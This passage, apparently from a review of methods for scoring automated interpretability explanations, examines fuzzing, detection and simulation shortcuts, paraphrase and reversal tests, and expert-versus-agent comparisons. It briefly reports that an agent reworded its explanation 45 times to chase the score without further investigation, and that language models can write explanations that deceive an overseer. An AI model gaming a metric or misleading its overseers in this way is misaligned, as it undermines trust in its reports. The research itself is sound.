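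EleutherAI tested whether features that respond to 20 or fewer different tokens depend on context. It placed each token among 19 random tokens from the vocabulary and recorded whether the feature was still active. In the early layers of GPT-2, a substantial share of the 1,000 features it sampled per test did not depend on context by this measure. For these features, an explanation that names the words is correct, and hard negatives containing those words would be rare because the words nearly always activate the feature.

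Ma and colleagues come closer to separating words from topic by inserting the typical words of reasoning into texts about other things. Their paraphrases keep the reasoning but change the words, as does the cue-word removal by Wang and colleagues. Both groups studied what activates a feature, but they did not check whether an explanation that confused the words with the reasoning would receive a high score.

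None of these studies varies shared words and shared topic separately while scoring explanations. In 2024, EleutherAI suggested two changes to the texts that would help do this, as ideas for future work on fuzzing. One is to replace the activating tokens with synonyms that do not activate the feature, which keeps the topic but changes the word. The other is to have a language model rewrite the surrounding context, which keeps the word and may change the topic. Researchers could use both kinds of text in a detection test, check that the feature is inactive on them, and report a separate score for each kind.

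Until someone does this, a lower score on hard negatives is difficult to interpret. The fall to chance in EleutherAI's scores shows that the explanations were poor at separating neighbouring features, but the neighbours' texts could have shared words with the activating texts, or a topic, or both. Explanations like "the word bank" could produce the same fall as explanations like "money and finance", but only a fall caused by the first kind would be evidence that the original scores had rewarded word matching.

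## Scores that can be earned without reading the explanation

Better comparison texts don't help if the way a test is built reveals its answers. Chen looked for this problem in public scoring data, using simple programs that ignored both the explanation and the words of the passages. On a large set of fuzzing runs, a program that counted marks scored 0.969, while the language models that did the task properly averaged 0.838. Chen also looked for signs that the language models were using the same shortcut, and mostly didn't find them.

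### Counting the marks

In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the explanation. In an activating passage, Neuronpedia's software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. In a non-activating passage, it marks random tokens, as many as the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which aren't marked in the activating passages. If a typical activating passage has one strongly active token and two weak ones, it will have one mark, and the non-activating passages will have three.

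Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page describes the random marks as having "the same proportion" as those in activating passages. Chen found an average of 3.6 marks in the non-activating passages and 1.9 in the activating ones.

The main data were 1,001 stored runs on 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. Chen's counting rule answers "no" if a passage has exactly as many marks as the software gives non-activating passages, and "yes" otherwise. In one run, every non-activating passage had two marks and every activating passage had one, so the rule classified all 25 passages correctly.

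Neuronpedia stores the scorers' verdicts but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's rules. A published version of the software produced the same marks for every passage. It also reproduced the stored order of the passages, which depends on the same random seed, in all 2,030 runs Chen used. The reconstruction is therefore probably right, although exactly which version Neuronpedia ran is unknown.

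The counting rule has an unfair advantage because Chen supplies it with the number of marks that non-activating passages receive. Chen therefore tried rules that don't use that number. Chen developed these rules by looking at the data, so Chen then tested two of them, unchanged, on 500 new features.

| Rule for answering yes | First 500 GPT-2 features | 500 new GPT-2 features | 12 Gemma 2 2B features |
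|---|---|---|---|
| Number of marks differs from the number given to non-activating passages | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| The marks form one unbroken stretch | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| Language models, for comparison | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

The rule about unbroken stretches is the most worrying, because a scorer could apply it to a single passage without knowing anything about the software. It probably works because a feature's strong activations tend to fall on one token or neighbouring ones, while random marks are scattered. But it did worse than the language models on Gemma, where the passages were 127 tokens long and had many more marks. The other rule that doesn't use the extra number did slightly better than the language models on Gemma, but with only 27 runs the difference could easily be due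 to chance.

EleutherAI's current software, delphi, has a different flaw. It marks the 25th token in every non-activating passage of 32 tokens, but in only 4.3% of activating passages. In Chen's reimplementation, a rule that checked only this token scored 0.978.

### The position of the peak

The stored GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long, and the software cuts them so that the strongest activation falls in the middle. In 91.3% of the activating passages, the peak is on the ninth token. A program can therefore simulate the activations easily by predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest.

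Suppose a set has 20 activating passages, each with a single active token in the middle, and five non-activating ones. If all the activations are equally strong, the formula for lists of zeros and ones applies, with $N=425$, $n=k=20$ and $m=25$:

$$r=\frac{425\times 20-20\times 25}{\sqrt{20\times 405\times 25\times 400}}=\frac{8000}{9000}\approx 0.89$$

On the 500 real features, where activations vary and other tokens are active too, the program averaged 0.732. Chen compared the program with Jev on 49 features. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The program scored 0.720, and Jev, which had the explanations, scored 0.478.

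Neuronpedia doesn't store simulation scores for these passages, so this is a risk for anyone who reuses them rather than evidence that published scores are too high. The Gemma passages don't have the problem because their peaks can fall anywhere.

The middle token also helps in fuzzing. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked scored 0.979 on the GPT-2 runs. That score is partly due to the fixed random seed, which rarely puts a wrong mark in the middle. If the positions were drawn afresh, about a fifth of the non-activating passages would have a mark there, and the rule would score 0.880.

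### Credit for passages and credit for tokens

OpenAI's simulation data mix passages that strongly activate a neuron with random ones, and the files list the five strongest passages first. In Chen's sample of 400 neurons, predicting 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for the rest gave an average correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's published simulations averaged 0.160. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so it couldn't have used this cue.

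Chen also calculated the highest score possible without distinguishing between the tokens in a passage. This maximum is 0.288, reached by predicting the passage's true average activation for every token. A scorer couldn't make these predictions without the recorded activations, but the result shows how much of the score it could earn by getting only the passage averages right.

A simulation score can be split into a part for tokens and a part for passages:

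$$r=\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}\;r_{\text{within}}+\sqrt{B\hat B}\;r_{\text{between}}$$

The within-passage correlation, $r_{\text{within}}$, is the correlation between the real activations and the predictions after subtracting each passage's average activation from its activations and its average prediction from its predictions. The between-passage correlation, $r_{\text{between}}$, is the correlation between these two sets of averages, with more weight on longer passages. $B$ is the share of the variation in the real activations that comes from differences between passages, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions.

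This example has two passages, "Please don't stop now" and "She ordered frozen pizza", and counts each word as a token. The feature has an activation of 8 on "stop" and 0 on every other token. The average activation is 2 in the first passage and 0 in the second, and $B$ is one seventh. All three scorers in the table predict 0 throughout the second passage.

| Prediction for "Please don't stop now" | Within-passage part | Between-passage part | Score |
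|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | −0.29 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

The first scorer is told only which passage activates the feature, and it still gets 0.38. An explanation that identifies the right kind of passage deserves some credit, but the combined score doesn't show where the credit came from. When Chen gave Jev the 400 OpenAI neurons with GPT-4's explanations, Jev averaged 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from telling passages apart and only 0.010 from finding the right tokens.

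The split is more useful for catching explanations that name only a topic than those that name only a word. On text without bus stops, the explanation "the word stop" picks out exactly the right token in each passage, so it would get full credit for both parts.

### Whether language models use the cues

A shortcut in the data inflates a score only if the scorer uses it. To test this, Chen rebuilt the fuzzing passages so that each non-activating passage copied the marks of an activating passage of the same length, leaving the words, explanations and passage order unchanged. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, which is chance level. Llama 3.1 70B, which Chen ran locally, had scored 0.861 on the original passages, and its score changed by only −0.001 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003). Its score would have fallen if it had been counting marks.

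A second model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.028 higher without the cues. That result is less reliable because the software couldn't parse a quarter of the model's answers.

Llama rejected 97% of the wrongly marked passages with either set of marks. Its overall score implies that it accepted only about three quarters of the correctly marked ones, so nearly all the points it lost were for rejecting correct marks. An overly broad explanation loses points when it leads Llama to accept wrong marks, and random marks gave Llama few chances to make that mistake.

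An earlier control also suggests that scorers use the explanations. Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.51 with randomly assigned explanations, compared with 0.76 with the explanations their pipeline normally produced. A scorer that only counted marks would have done equally well with both.

There is some evidence on the other side. Among correctly marked passages from the same run, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 24 percentage points less likely to accept those with no mark in the middle. Llama was only about four points less likely to accept the same passages, a difference that could be chance. If the gap arose because these passages are harder to judge, the difficulty would have to affect Gemini far more than Llama. Neither model seemed to use the number of marks.

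A scorer trained on data like these is more likely to pick up the shortcuts. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages of 360 features to predict which tokens were active. On other features, it scored 0.526 when trained with explanations and 0.438, or 83% as much, when trained without them. Some of the 0.438 could come from learning which kinds of words usually activate features rather than from position. The model trained with explanations fell to 0.193 on passages where the peak was in a random place.

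### Whether the cues change comparisons

If a cue raised every score by the same amount, comparisons between features, explainers or SAEs would still be right.

Chen used Jev to test whether the position cue distorted the ranking of the 49 features. Jev's simulation scores on the stored passages had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on new passages without the cue, and a correlation of 0.512 with the scores of the program that always predicts the middle token. Chen had decided beforehand to conclude that the cue distorted the ranking only if the second correlation was clearly higher than the first. It was lower, so the test found no evidence of distortion.

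The test may not have been sensitive enough to find any distortion. Chen added an artificial position cue to the passages of half the features in a similar set, and the test missed it in all 200 trials. But that cue raised the scores without changing the ranking much, so there was little distortion to find. We still don't know how well the test would detect a real change in the ranking.

Jev's average score also fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the new ones. The position cue could explain the drop, but so could length, since the new passages were longer. Chen separated the two effects by cutting the same activating passages in four ways.

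| | 17 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in the middle | 0.462 | 0.380 |
| Peak in a random place | 0.471 | 0.385 |

Shorter passages raised the score by about 0.08, while putting the peak in the middle made almost no difference. Scores from passages of different lengths are therefore hard to compare even when the explanations are equally good.

Chen rescored one pair of SAEs for which Paulo and colleagues had published a fuzzing gap. In the published results, on Gemma 2 9B, the SAE with 131,000 latents had a median score 0.03 higher than the one with 16,000. Using a local copy of Llama, Chen scored the larger SAE 0.025 lower on average, and 0.021 lower with the cues removed. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. The cues don't seem to explain the published gap, but Chen also couldn't reproduce it.

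### Passages without the cues

The new passages are the best evidence that a scorer can use the explanations, because guessing by position earns almost nothing on them. Chen ran GPT-2 small on web text and cut ten 64-token passages for nearly every feature, five activating and five random, with the activation peaks at random positions. Always predicting the middle token now scored 0.003, and the best fixed position, chosen after seeing the results, scored 0.015.

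Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, where each feature gets an explanation written for another. The real explanation scored higher for 46 of the 49 features. About 0.285 of the score came from finding the right tokens within passages, so Jev did more than tell activating passages from random ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

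The result doesn't hold for every scorer. Two open models of the same general type as Jev did no better with real explanations than with shuffled ones on OpenAI's neurons. Jev's design and training data are secret, and Chen presents Jev as proof that a scorer can pass this test rather than as a recommendation.

### What a shuffled explanation can show

The cues Chen found are structural rather than lexical, and removing them doesn't add any mentions of bus stops to the comparison texts. So the explanation "the word stop" could still get a perfect score on passages with matched marks and randomly placed peaks.

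Shuffling explanations between features doesn't detect word matching either, because a scorer that only matched words would also do badly with another feature's explanation. A large drop in the score shows that the scorer used the explanation, but not whether it used more than the words. A stricter control would replace the explanation with one that has the same words but a different meaning.

There is direct evidence that Jev often answers by the familiar meaning of "yes" instead of the definition it is given. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave it 1,200 questions with two possible answers, each with a short name and a definition. They then swapped the names, so that "yes" might stand for "No human attention is warranted" and "no" for "A human should inspect this run". A model that followed the definitions would choose the same definition after the swap.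 Jev switched definitions on 32.5% of the questions when the names were "yes" and "no", but on only 2.1% when they were "0" and "1", barely more than when it answered the same questions twice.

Chen's simulation test used a different type of question, with numbered levels whose descriptions matched their order, so the 0.331 result may not be affected. But the experiment makes it harder to assume that Jev applies an explanation as written, especially one that uses a familiar word in an unusual way.

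A similar problem appears in research on explaining text classifiers. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict a classifier's answers, for example which profession it would assign to a biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a model that always gave the correct profession would score 0.5. Without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, the models still scored above 0.7 on several datasets, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations helped only slightly.

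Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents that shortcut but creates another. The "explanation" that then scored best was just the name of the class, such as "surgeon". It raised the score by revealing what the label stood for, which the models would otherwise have had to infer from other explanations or from examples of the classifier's answers. It contained no information about how the classifier reached its decisions.

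### Chen's reporting rule

Chen proposes two conditions for counting a score as evidence about an explanation. Write $s(e)$ for the score with the real explanation, $s(\tilde e)$ for the score with a shuffled one, and $S$ for the best score that any explanation-free rule gets on the same passages, from a set of rules chosen in advance. The conditions are

$$s(e)>S\qquad\text{and}\qquad s(\tilde e)\le S$$

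The stored GPT-2 fuzzing scores fail the first condition (0.838 is less than 0.969). Jev's scores on the new passages meet both conditions, but the second only narrowly (0.013 against 0.015). When the best rule scores close to zero, random variation could easily push a shuffled explanation above it, so the second condition needs some margin.

The first condition is also stricter than necessary to show that the scorer used the explanation. If a scorer gets 0.84 with the real explanation and 0.50 with a shuffled one on the same passages, the explanation must have made the difference, even if a counting rule gets 0.97. The condition is more useful as a warning about the score's level, because a reader who sees only "0.84" can't tell how much of it required an explanation.

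Chen recommends four checks for future benchmarks:

1. Report the best explanation-free rule beside every score.
2. Cut passages so that the peak falls in a random place, and include the special token that marks the beginning of a text when computing activations.
3. Choose the marks in non-activating passages from the same distribution as those in activating passages.
4. Report the within-passage part of every simulation score.

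The special token in the second check matters because a language model's internal numbers are unusually large at the first position. When Chen left the token out, a real word took that position, and a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation fell on it. The median correlation between the recomputed activations and Neuronpedia's was 0.08 without the token and 0.98 with it.

The third check has a mathematical guarantee. For any rule that uses only the marks,

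$$\mathrm{BA}\le\tfrac12(1+d)$$

where $\mathrm{BA}$ is balanced accuracy and $d$ is the total variation distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, from 0 to 1. Suppose every activating passage has one mark, while 40% of the non-activating passages have one and the rest have more. For a rule that only counts marks, $d$ is 0.6, and it can score at most 0.80. If the marks have the same distribution in both kinds of passage, $d$ is 0 and no such rule can be expected to do better than guessing.

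### Scoring latents with no explanation

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, remove the explanation from the evaluation, whereas Chen wants proof that it contributed to the score. They argue that a low score can come from a badly written explanation rather than from the latent, and that a latent might have a recognisable pattern that is hard to put into words. They call a latent interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from those that don't.

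Their main test is intruder detection, in which the judge sees five passages of 32 tokens and has to pick out the intruder. Four of the passages activate the latent at a similar strength, while the intruder activates other latents but not this one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The activating tokens are marked in the four passages, and random tokens are marked in the intruder.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents of a small language model and were right 64% of the time. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Paulo and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.69 between fuzzing scores and human ratings, but in that study the people and the model did different tasks.

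The test avoids the explainer's mistakes, but the way it is built could still give away answers. The intruder has about as many marks as the other passages, so counting marks reveals little. But its marks are placed at random, so they may be scattered even when the real ones are next to each other. Paulo and Belrose don't report how well a rule based only on the marks would identify the intruder.

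The test also does little to separate words from meanings. For a latent that is active on "bank" only in its financial sense, the judge would see four passages with "bank" marked and perhaps a fifth with "the" marked. The judge could find the intruder by matching words, just as easily as if the latent responded to every "bank". In an earlier version of the paper, from 2025, Paulo and Belrose found that the language model's intruder scores for 56 latents had a correlation of 0.74 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. This suggests that the marked tokens affect the result more than the surrounding context does.

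This isn't necessarily a fault for Paulo and Belrose's purpose, because a latent that responds to one word is interpretable by their definition. Their scores can help someone choose between SAEs without depending on an explainer, but they can't show whether "the word bank" or "bank in its financial sense" is the right label for a latent.

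## Scores of reworded, reversed and optimised explanations

Researchers can test a scorer by changing the explanation while keeping the passages fixed. The score should stay the same if they reword the explanation without changing its meaning, and fall if they change the meaning but keep the words.

Suppose again that a feature is active when a bank refuses someone a loan. The ten activating passages all read like "The bank refused her a loan", and the ten comparison passages are about cats and pizzas. The table gives the balanced accuracy.

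| Explanation | Scorer that applies the meaning | Scorer that looks for the words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: "a bank refuses someone a loan" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded: "a lender turns down a borrower" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Reversed: "a bank grants someone a loan" | 0.50 | 1.00 |

This test works without hard negatives. A scorer that correctly applies the reversed explanation answers no to every activating passage, so it scores 0.50 even on random comparison texts. Altered explanations can show whether the scorer is at fault, but detecting an explanation that is merely too broad, like "the word stop", still requires hard negatives.

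### Rewording

Van der Ben and colleagues ran the rewording half of this experiment on 267 SAE features from Pythia-160M and 256 from Apertus-8B. They instructed Gemini Flash to write three paraphrases of each explanation that varied the vocabulary and sentence structure but kept the exact meaning. Gemini Flash then scored the original and all three paraphrases on the same passages.

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the differences between features with the changes in a single feature's score:

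$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If every feature keeps its score under all four wordings, the ICC is 1. If the four versions of one explanation differ in score as much as explanations of different features do, the ICC is about 0, and estimates can be slightly negative. The table also shows the results of changing the explainer or the passages. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

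| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |

Simulation and detection scores depended little on phrasing. On Pythia, about nine of the ten features with the highest detection scores stayed in the top ten after the explanations were reworded. Only about three of the ten features with the highest fuzzing scores did.

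Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing responds to surface wording rather than meaning, but their fuzzing scores were close to chance to begin with, averaging about 0.57 on Pythia and 0.52 on Apertus. The scores in their published examples differ by multiples of 0.05, which fits a test with 20 passages. Guessing on 20 passages would give scores with a standard deviation of 0.11, and the actual standard deviations were 0.09 to 0.11. Rewording changed a typical feature's score by less than two answers out of 20. On Pythia, fuzzing scores were also slightly more consistent when the passages and the explanation both changed than when only the wording changed, although the margins of error overlap.

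So most of the instability in fuzzing scores could be noise. Noise in the test as a whole can't fully explain it, because detection scores had a similar overall spread and stayed stable under rewording. Scoring the same unchanged explanation several times would settle the question. If fuzzing scores varied as much as they did under rewording, the wording would not be the cause. Van der Ben and colleagues did not include that control.

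The high figures for simulation and detection also need some care. The printed simulation prompt specifies one number per text, although the paper describes the test as predicting an activation for each token. The 0.86 and 0.93 may therefore apply to something closer to graded detection. Gemini Flash might also recognise its own paraphrases unusually easily. This doesn't seem to have affected the results much, because when GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases instead, the ICC was 0.80 for simulation, 0.87 for detection and 0.33 for fuzzing.

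More basically, a scorer could ignore the explanation and still do perfectly on this test, because it would give all four versions the same score. The average scores provide some evidence about word matching. The explainer had just read activating passages, so its original explanations probably shared more words with such passages than the paraphrases did. A scorer that matched words should therefore have given the paraphrases lower scores. On Pythia the average simulation score fell only from 0.67 to about 0.64, and on Apertus the averages for simulation and detection changed by no more than 0.01. This is mild evidence against heavy word matching. It would be stronger if the instructions had required the paraphrases to avoid the key words.

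### The same explanation on different passages

Scores changed much more with the choice of passages shown to the explainer. Van der Ben and colleagues drew ten passages at random from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly and had the explainer write a new explanation from them, repeating this five times. For Pythia, the ten features with the highest detection scores in one draw had, on average, fewer than one feature in common with the top ten in another.

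One feature received almost the same explanation in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 each time.

Part of the instability in simulation affected all the features at once. Pythia's average simulation score was −0.12 in one draw and 0.52 in another, and the averages for Apertus rose and fell in the same order. With more than 150 features per model, independent sampling would move an average by only a few hundredths, so something else must have differed between the draws. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the ICC would still be very low without this shared shift, at about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus.

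### Reversing the meaning

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* comes closest to testing the other half of the experiment. It uses 80 artificial features that respond strongly to one kind of scene and moderately to another. In a made-up example, a feature might be strongly active on storms at sea and moderately active on storms on land. The correct explanation describes this pattern, and the reversed one swaps "sea" and "land". The two explanations use the same words and have about the same length, so a scorer can tell them apart only by their meaning.

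Each scoring method rated both explanations on 18 sets of three passages, with one passage for each level of activation. The table shows how often the correct explanation got the higher score. In the last column a tie counts as half, so a method that couldn't distinguish the two explanations would get about 0.5.

| Scoring method | Correct explanation scored higher | Share, with ties counting half |
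|---|---|---|
| Ranking three passages by activation | 80 of 80 | 1.00 |
| Predicting activation on a scale | 67 of 80 | 0.88 |
| Detection | at most 22 of 80 | 0.58 |
| A second yes-or-no method | at most 22 of 80 | 0.31 |
| An adapted form of fuzzing | at most 22 of 80 | 0.24 |

Detection gave the two explanations the same score for at least 49 features, which is correct because detection tests only whether a feature is active. The ranking method, which the paper itself proposes, tests exactly the information that the reversal changes.

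The last two rows are stranger because, in the adapted fuzzing test, the reversed explanation beat the correct one for at least 41 of the 80 features. Inability to see differences in strength cannot explain this, so something in how the test presented the passages must have favoured the false explanation. The paper used its own adaptation, so the result may not hold for fuzzing as others run it.

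The experiment reverses only the strength of the response, so it doesn't show how a scorer would treat "a bank grants someone a loan". No large-scale study of real features seems to have built false explanations from the same words as the true ones. Shuffled explanations, like those Chen used, change both the words and the meaning.

Such a study would be fairly cheap, because it could reuse existing passages. Suppose the correct explanation scored 0.84, a shuffled one 0.50, and a false one with the same words 0.80. Then the words alone would account for

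$$\frac{0.80-0.50}{0.84-0.50}\approx 88\%$$

of the advantage over a shuffled explanation. The hard part would be writing the false explanations. "A bank refuses someone a loan" has an obvious opposite, but "legal terms" doesn't. Researchers would also need to check against the recorded activations that each altered explanation really was false.

### Making an explanation broader or narrower

Oikarinen and colleagues altered what an explanation covers without rewriting it. They started with the list of inputs to which a correct explanation applies. In one check they removed a random half of the list, as if the explanation were too narrow. In the other they added random inputs until the list was twice as long, as if the explanation were too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. They required the score to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both real ones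 and idealised ones that match a concept perfectly.

A feature that is active on one text in a thousand shows most clearly why many measures fail. The table shows the scores a perfect explanation of it would get on a large random sample after each change.

| Measure | Covers half of the right texts | Covers all of them and as many wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
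| Plain accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

There are as many wrong texts as right ones, but the wrong ones make up only a thousandth of the texts on which the feature is inactive. Balanced accuracy divides the number of wrong texts by this much larger total, so the mistake barely affects the score.

Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 measures, and five passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, and two others that also handle rare features well (intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve). Recall, balanced accuracy, AUROC and correlation on top-and-random passages failed the check for overly broad explanations. On real neurons, balanced accuracy fell by the required amount only 54% of the time, AUROC 59% and top-and-random correlation 60%. Precision failed the check for narrow explanations,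 and plain accuracy failed both checks.

These failures apply to the usual forms of all three scores, since detection and fuzzing report balanced accuracy or AUROC and the original simulation test used top-and-random passages. They are also relevant to word matching. Oikarinen and colleagues count an explanation as too broad if it omits context the feature needs, such as "bird" for a feature that responds only to flying birds, and "the word stop" is wrong in the same way. They imitated this mistake by adding random inputs, and got essentially the same results when they used real broader categories.

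A further test used neurons whose function was already known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. It mixed correct and incorrect explanations and checked how well each measure ranked the correct ones first. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores near 0. Correlation averaged 0.88 on ordinary samples but 0.66 on top-and-random ones. The formula was the same both times, so the choice of samples caused the drop.

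For the same reason, replacing balanced accuracy with F1 would not fix a detection test. Suppose the test has 100 activating passages and 100 random ones, and the explanation covers twice as many texts as it should. For the feature in the table, it would wrongly cover 0.1 of the random passages on average, and its F1 would still be above 0.999. F1 works in the table because the sample contains activating texts at their natural rate, but finding 100 of them at that rate takes 100,000 texts. It takes less work to look for texts that the explanation covers, as Huang and colleagues did.

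### Training an explainer on activations

Tests that use texts a model has written from the explanation have the opposite bias. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such texts never include everything a feature responds to, so the tests favour narrow explanations. An explanation that names one reliable trigger can score well even if it leaves out all the others.

*SAEExplainer* uses a test of this kind to train an explainer. The explainer receives a feature's decoder direction instead of example passages and first learns to imitate explanations from Neuronpedia. It then writes several candidate explanations for each new feature, and another model writes texts to fit each candidate. A candidate's reward is the highest activation that any of its texts produces:

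$$s(e)=\max_{t\in T_e} a(t)$$

Here $T_e$ is the set of texts written from explanation $e$, and $a(t)$ is the feature's activation on text $t$. Training teaches the explainer to prefer the best candidate over a plausible one with a clearly lower reward, then repeats with new candidates.

An abstract explanation can be worse than one that names a word. Neuronpedia's GPT-5 explanation described one feature in Llama 3.1 8B as responding to third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in "-s". A text about an analyst who "checks" figures and "signs" a report fits that description but did not activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* described the same feature as responding to film titles that include the word "Hates". A text with invented titles such as "She Hates Paris" produced an activation of 12.4, about four times the highest value Neuronpedia had stored.

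"Hates" is a verb ending in "-s", so Neuronpedia's explanation covered the right word and thousands of others. Ordinary detection should catch this mistake, because most random passages contain such a verb. The new explanation is clearly more accurate, but the published example doesn't show whether the feature depends on a film title or would respond to "she hates mornings" just as well.

The reward can't settle questions like that, because a single strong activation is enough for full marks. Given "the word bank" as the explanation of a feature for financial banks, a model might write four texts about rivers and one about a loan. The loan text would earn full marks, and the other four wouldn't lower the reward. Basing the training reward on a test with similar features, like McCann's discrimination scoring, would give the explainer a stronger incentive to describe the context.

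The trained explainer produces better results on several measures. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, its explanations had a 46% success rate at generating texts that activate the feature, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default explanations and 40% for those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. This improvement is unsurprising because the measure closely resembles the reward. The changes during training also fit the bias towards narrow explanations. One explanation began as "references to naval ships and their specifications", with a success rate of zero, and ended as a description of shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, with a success rate of 100%. The success rate can't show whether the new explanation is an accurate correction or describes only the feature's strongest trigger.

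A high score is even weaker evidence when the explainer may be trying to mislead. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) reports that language models can write explanations that deceive an overseer and still score about as well as reference labels.

### Explanations by human experts

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared explanations for 27 features of Gemma 2 2B. The explanations came from interpretability researchers who tested prompts and steered the model on Neuronpedia, from an AI agent that could run experiments on the feature, and from EleutherAI's delphi. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them all.

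| Source of the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Average, including a third score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |

The experts had the best explanation for only one of the 27 features. (The post's summary makes the gap look larger by comparing their 58% for detection with the other methods' overall averages.)

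Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human explanations better because they cover weak activations and unusual cases, define clear boundaries and mention effects on the output. These were their own criteria, and the experts wrote to meet them, so this isn't an independent judgement. But one example is hard to explain unless the scorer made mistakes. Delphi's explanation of a feature was the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, scored 59%.

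The longer explanation applies to every passage that the shorter one covers. The shorter one, "so far", could score 97.5% only if it fitted nearly all of the activating passages, and the phrases the longer one adds, "thus far" and "to date", should be rare in random text. A scorer that applied both explanations correctly to the same passages would therefore have given them similar scores. Claude Haiku may have had trouble using a statement about individual words to answer a question about whole passages. The form of the explanation changed the score by almost 40 points, far more than the paraphrases in van der Ben and colleagues' experiment typically did.

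Another human explanation, about grammatical words in unusual roles, scored 30.5% on detection, well below the 50% that guessing would give. Either the scorer consistently misapplied the explanation, or the explanation was wrong in a way that the experts' manual tests didn't reveal.

The low scores for human explanations were not all mistakes. For one feature, the experts wrote that it anticipates a next word related to applications. That explanation describes a causal role, which detection doesn't test, and it scored 55%. Delphi's explanation described the text that activates the feature and scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better described by their effect on the output, and that automated methods get all of these wrong.

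They suggest that the scores may have a ceiling because many SAE features have no clean description, and they call the low human scores weak evidence for this. A ceiling could explain why the agent and delphi did about equally well, but not why the experts scored about 14 points below the agent, since explanations limited only by a shared ceiling should get similar scores.

The agent's behaviour helps show what the scores reward. It had a tool for steering the model but rarely used it, because the results didn't improve detection or fuzzing scores. On one feature it tested four theories, then tried 45 rewordings of its explanation to gain two percentage points, without investigating further. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its explanations became more like delphi's. A simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result did better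 than both the agent and delphi.

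## Whether high scores predict the effects of interventions

A researcher who steers with a feature labelled "bank loans" expects the model to start writing about bank loans. Simulation, detection and fuzzing don't test whether it will, but high scores on them could still predict it. Researchers have looked for this link by changing the activations of neurons and latents and comparing the effects with the explanations. They have mostly found a weak link or none, although several of their experiments could have missed one.

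### Ways to change an activation

Ablation removes a feature's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average. The change in the output shows how much the model relied on the feature. Steering holds the activation at a high value, or adds to it, which shows what the feature promotes. An interchange intervention replaces the feature's activation with the one it has on a different text, which shows whether the feature carries the information that differs between the two texts. The table shows all three applied to a made-up feature that later layers use to interpret "bank" as a financial institution.

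| Intervention | What the researcher does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets the feature to zero while the model reads "At the bank she asked for a" | "Loan" becomes less likely |
| Steering | Holds the feature at a high value while the model writes about the weather | The model brings up money |
| Interchange | Runs the model on "At the bank she asked for a" with the activation from "We had lunch on the river bank" | The model continues as if she were by a river |

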